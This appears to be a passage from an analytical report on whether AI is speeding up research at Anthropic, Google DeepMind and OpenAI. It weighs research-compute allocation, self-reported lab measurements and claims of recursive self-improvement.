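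That conclusion holds only if the supply of experiments did not also speed up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that once AI makes researchers more productive, a developer has good reason to give them more chips. In Tadepalli's formula, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Tripling the pace would take about 7.4 times as much labour if research compute stayed fixed, but only three times as much if research compute also tripled. Allowing for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's argument is about the chips Anthropic uses for research.

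If extra chips caused much of the doubling, it is weak evidence for a software-only explosion, in which there would be no extra chips. Anthropic has the figures that would settle this and has begun to publish some. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report three things, one of which is how they divide their computing power.

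### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reports that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had seen no significant acceleration in its own work. AI was writing most of the company's production code, but people still had to guide or add to about 88% of the changes, and its internal measure of capability was rising no faster than before. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

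Some weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the company, gave a different impression in an interview that The News International reported in November. He described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the company's recent gains. Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI might do a large and growing part of the research just to keep progress at its old pace. But the report relies on measurements that Google DeepMind made of itself and chose to publish, and the interview included no measurement of the effect.

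OpenAI has mostly published figures on how much work its AI does, such as the ratio of agent workdays to human workdays and the length of the internal tasks its agents can complete reliably. Neither measures how fast its models are improving. Like Google DeepMind, OpenAI chose its own measures and holds the data.

Cunningham and colleagues note that in July OpenAI reported a 100-fold increase over six months in the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding. The share must have started below 1%, so it may still not be large. But chips that run AI programmers can't run experiments at the same time, so OpenAI evidently judged that more AI labour justified using fewer chips for experiments than it could have. It would have had little reason to do this if experiments were already the only thing limiting its research.
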